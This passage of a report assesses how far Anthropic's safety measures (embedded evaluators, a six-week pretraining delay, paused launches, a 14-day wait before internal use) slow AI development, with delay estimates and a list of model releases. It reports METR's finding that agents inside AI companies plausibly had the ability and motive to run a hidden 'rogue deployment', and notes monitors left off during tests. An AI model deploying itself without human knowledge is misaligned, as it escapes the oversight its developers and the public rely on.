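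Anthropic could still benefit if it met the safety requirements for passing each threshold before its rivals did, so it would matter a great deal who wrote the tests. Burry's version of the theory also remains plausible, because a start-up well below the threshold might have more trouble raising money once investors knew that a regulator could block its best model. The critics' suspicion is most reasonable on these points, and lawmakers could address much of it by keeping Anthropic and its largest competitors from designing the tests that decide who may go ahead.

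## How much Anthropic's own measures have slowed development

By early December 2026, Anthropic had taken several of the steps Amodei asks of the whole industry. It had let outside evaluators into the company, delayed a training run, paused launches and promised to wait two weeks before its researchers use each new frontier model. Estimates of how much time these measures could gain range from two days to about five weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

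### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Three days after Dreamforce, Anthropic said it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), a team led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will look for weaknesses in models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's share comes to about $200 million a year, or 0.3 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

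Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to avoid findings that would deter them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

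METR is better placed to criticise Anthropic because it took no payment for its assessment of the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have workspace and company equipment at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can make them redact details in certain sensitive categories, and it decides which details fall into those categories.

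Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so the talks could lead to a subsidiary of Huang's company evaluating Anthropic. That could break Anthropic's own rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, since Nvidia has invested in Anthropic.

### What METR's access has achieved

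The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated it as 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public has this less reassuring figure only because METR, an outside reader, published it in its November reports.

Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR kept the right to disclose that material was missing and whether any findings depended on it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore know how uncertain METR was, but can't judge which interpretation is best.

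Even an accurate warning slows a company down only if someone acts on it. Between March and June 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its June progress report, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. OpenAI still left its monitors off in the July tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

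### The White House Accord

In its October update, Anthropic also said it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is probably the set of voluntary standards that Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September.

In November, Amodei compared the accord to Anthropic's own measures, writing that it "advocated similar steps across the industry." But a company could keep a pledge to work with auditors by hiring one to test a finished model for a week, which would be much less than embedding evaluators.

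Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI had already let METR in for six days in August to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Google had given METR access to internal models earlier in the year. Both arrangements were temporary, and it is unclear whether either company has since admitted a standing team like the one at Anthropic.

### The six-week training delay

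On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, its most direct attempt to slow down. The company wanted the time mainly to meet stricter requirements it had set for aligning the models and protecting their weights, or trained parameters, from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

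Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic is risking, since six weeks would be half of a three-month lead over its closest rival.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR's team could help settle the question by comparing Amodei's statement with Anthropic's earlier training schedule.

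Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The model projects when AI will automate all coding, automate AI research, and outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Progress in the model depends partly on how much computing power companies devote to research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The forecasters supply their own estimates for the uncertain quantities, so the results reflect their judgement as well as data.

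The crucial assumption is that Anthropic delays one training run from November to January but continues its research. Its staff and agents can keep testing ideas with existing models, perhaps on chips that pretraining would otherwise have used. The run will then use better methods in January than it would have in November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an algorithmic overhang and gives it as a reason not to delay training itself.

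In the long run, Anthropic loses mainly the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. That loss can be small. In a much simpler calculation than Lifland's, if a new model would make research *k* times as fast and arrives *W* days late, the company falls behind by *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| How much the next model speeds up research | Lasting delay from a 42-day wait |
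|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2 days |
| 8 percent | 3 days |
| 25 percent | 8 days |
| 100 percent | 21 days |

Lifland's result is therefore about what one would expect if the next model made research 5 to 8 percent faster. That range may be too low, because METR thinks Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before. But even if the model made research 25 percent faster, the six weeks would slow development by little more than one week.

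The calculation would be wrong if the next model were the dangerous one. Delaying that model could postpone the danger by most of the six weeks, because there would be no later generation in which to catch up. A six-week delay would also matter more in a year or two if models by then contributed much more to research. This is one reason the AI Futures Project wants most of any slowdown to come late.

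Rival companies limit the benefit further. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks while it was four weeks ahead of everyone else, a rival would have reached the dangerous level four weeks after Anthropic would have, so the world would have gained only four weeks. If Anthropic had no lead, the world would have gained nothing. CA23 estimates that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, which suggests that even a complete stop would have gained less than a month.

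The benefits of better security may outweigh the delay. If it prevents the theft of Anthropic's next model, it keeps a less careful developer from getting that model without training it.

### Paused launches

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The pause could slow AI development a little by delaying income from new models and giving competitors less to copy. It also gives hospitals, software companies and others longer to prepare for whatever the next model makes possible.

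But as with any delayed launch, Anthropic's researchers can still use the unreleased model to build its successor.

Anthropic's paused launches are the measure closest to what Huang recommended at Dreamforce. The company doubted a product's safety, so it held the product back and kept working.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's third measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

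The wait could slow development more than the training delay because it applies to every new frontier model, including later ones that might speed up research far more. By the formula above, 14 days without a model that doubles the speed of research would set a company back seven days, and the wait for the next such model would set it back by a similar amount. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), while Lifland calculated the effect on two earlier milestones.

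| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Share of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Less than 1 percent |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 4 percent |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 8 percent |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | 10 percent |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | 35 percent |

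Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement does not confirm that the model is right. They also assume that the wait continues throughout AI's acceleration, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The gains are modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reached a higher figure of 84 days by assuming that six more generations, with a 14-day wait for each, would take AI beyond human control. He deliberately assumed that no progress happens during the waits, which is too generous to Anthropic, and still found the offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless".

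#### Ways around the wait

A company that trains a model continuously can choose when to call it finished, and so when the 14 days begin. Annawang, who proposed a similar rule shortly before Amodei's announcement, would start the period when the company gives an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. The company could not then use a different version or claim an earlier date.

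Companies can also improve an agent without training a new model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better harness, the software around a model, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Anthropic's researchers could build a better harness for last month's model while they waited for the new one.

#### Whether Anthropic should do more alone

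Häggström thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt them without a guarantee that competitors will too.

A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, defends Amodei with hypothetical odds. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent when someone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by dropping out. This is a reasonable argument against a permanent stop if the two numbers are roughly right and Anthropic's presence does not affect how fast other developers go.

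Amodei gives a reason to doubt that second condition. In November he wrote that Anthropic can influence the industry's safety practices more when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate. Any estimate of how much Anthropic has slowed AI should subtract how much it has sped up its competitors. Nobody has measured that effect, but even a small one would cancel out a slowdown of two or three days.

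The argument for staying in the race is also less convincing as a reason not to wait longer than as a reason not to drop out. If Anthropic alone waited 60 to 90 days, it might lose its lead, but it would still be close enough to the frontier to study advanced models and influence other companies.

### Releases since Dreamforce

The models released since Dreamforce show no sign of a slowdown.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
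|---|---|---|
| September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By October | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 23 October | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| Mid-November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
| By 18 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| By 18 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon ranked third overall, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but matched Fable as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. This suggests that some releases make existing abilities cheaper without advancing the frontier, so counting them exaggerates the pace of development. Carbon, however, scored nine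 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon.

OpenAI briefly postponed Astra in the week of Amodei's first essay. By October, AFP had reported in *'Mixed feelings'* that an engineer had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

Moonshot gave up some capability for safety by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new model was still far better at hacking. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, so nobody can recall them now.

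These releases are a better test of the September endorsements than of Anthropic's November measures. Companies had probably begun training many of these models before Amodei published his first essay, and delaying a training run from November to January will affect releases only later in 2027. But Altman and Hassabis supported Amodei's call in September, and their companies kept releasing new models rapidly through the autumn. METR's time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in late November.

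The industry has so far acted more in line with Huang's advice than Amodei's. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back products they had doubts about, but development continued across the industry. Huang has not softened his position, which he repeated to CBS News three days after Dreamforce. The principles Nvidia signed in early December do not commit it to a slowdown.
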